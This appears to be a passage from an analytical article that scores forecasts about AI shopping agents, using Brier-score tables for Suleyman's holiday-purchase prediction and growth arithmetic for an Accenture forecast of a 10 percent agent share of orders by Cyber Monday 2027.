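On this point Suleyman was more careful than Visa. Late in 2025, Visa expected millions of consumers to complete purchases through agents by the 2026 holidays, according to FinTech Global's *Visa pilots prove secure AI-driven payments are ready for mainstream use*. That was plausible and may well have come true, though millions of users can still be a very small share of shoppers. Visa also suggested that 2025 would be the last year people routinely shopped and checked out unaided, which was plainly wrong.

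### Scoring the forecast

The last column gives the Brier score for each reading, with "highly likely" again taken as 0.9.

| Reading | State in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A shopper can buy presents with an agent that asks before paying | true, and true in 2025 | 0.01 |
| A shopper can let an agent choose and pay without approving the basket | apparently true in the US; unclear in Britain | 0.01 for the US, if Wallet works as announced |
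| Agents do this correctly 99 percent of the time | not shown, and Visa's test points the other way | 0.81, unless strong new evidence appears by Christmas |
| Buying presents this way is ordinary | false | 0.81, but he didn't forecast it |
| Husain has bought a present with an autonomous agent | open until 25 December | 0.01 or 0.81 |

The last row is closest to what Husain said. Only he can settle it, and he could easily do so by making a single purchase for a follow-up interview. For a shopper with no such reason, 0.9 was far too high. If the real chance was one in ten, a forecast of 0.9 had an expected Brier score of 0.73, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1 (lower is better).

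The score in the reliability row is based on reading "buying presents with an agent" as a claim about a dependable agent. His separate deadlines for reliable agents run to June 2027, so Visa's results are evidence against the earlier dates but don't refute the whole forecast.

On balance, Suleyman was right that the product would exist, but he probably expected it to be reliable too soon. His remark that everyday use was "a while yet" away has proved more accurate than his widely reported prediction.

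### The next forecast: 10 percent by Cyber Monday 2027

Ndidi Oteh of Accenture made a newer forecast at the Fortune conference on 7 December. She said that agents had made fewer than 1 percent of American purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and that the figure would be closer to 10 percent in 2027. Asked whether she meant all purchases in the year, she narrowed it to the period around Cyber Monday and added "I think easily". Unlike Suleyman's forecast, hers has a number and a date, 29 November 2027.

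The growth it requires depends on where agents are now. If their share is s, it has to multiply by 10% / s in twelve months, and it has to double every

12 / log₂(10% / s) months

| Agents' share in 2026 | Growth needed in the share | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| 0.5% | 20-fold | 2.8 months |
| 0.4% | 25-fold | 2.6 months |
| 1 in 6,150 | 615-fold | 1.3 months |

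The number of agent orders must grow slightly faster than their share of all orders, because total online shopping is growing too. If total orders rise by 10 percent, a 25-fold rise in the share requires 27.5 times as many agent orders.

If agents' share of orders started at 0.4 percent, it could reach 10 percent with a 27.5-fold increase, far less than last year's 197-fold increase. But if it started at one order in 6,150, even another 197-fold increase would bring it to only about 3 percent. Whether the forecast is conservative or wildly optimistic therefore depends on the starting share, which nobody has measured well.

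Such growth may fade quickly. AI-referred visits multiplied nearly eightfold one year and less than twofold the next, though they were still a small part of retail traffic. If agent orders also only doubled in 2027, a share of 0.4 percent would become about 0.7 percent. Agents have more room to grow than referrals did, since Muse is still available only in North America and the models keep improving. But they also face obstacles to reaching 10 percent of orders that referrals don't. If shops with half of all orders still refuse agents next November, agents will have to place 20 percent of the orders at the other shops. And if only the 23 percent of adults who now trust AI with transactions use agents, those people will have to use them for more than two fifths of their purchases.

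These numbers make 10 percent look unlikely, perhaps a one-in-ten chance. That estimate assumes the count covers agents such as Muse and ChatGPT but not a shop's own assistant. If orders placed through Alexa on Amazon also count, the forecast is much easier to meet. Oteh didn't say which she meant. Adyen's share for the same four days in 2027 would be a reasonable test if Adyen still counts agents the same way.
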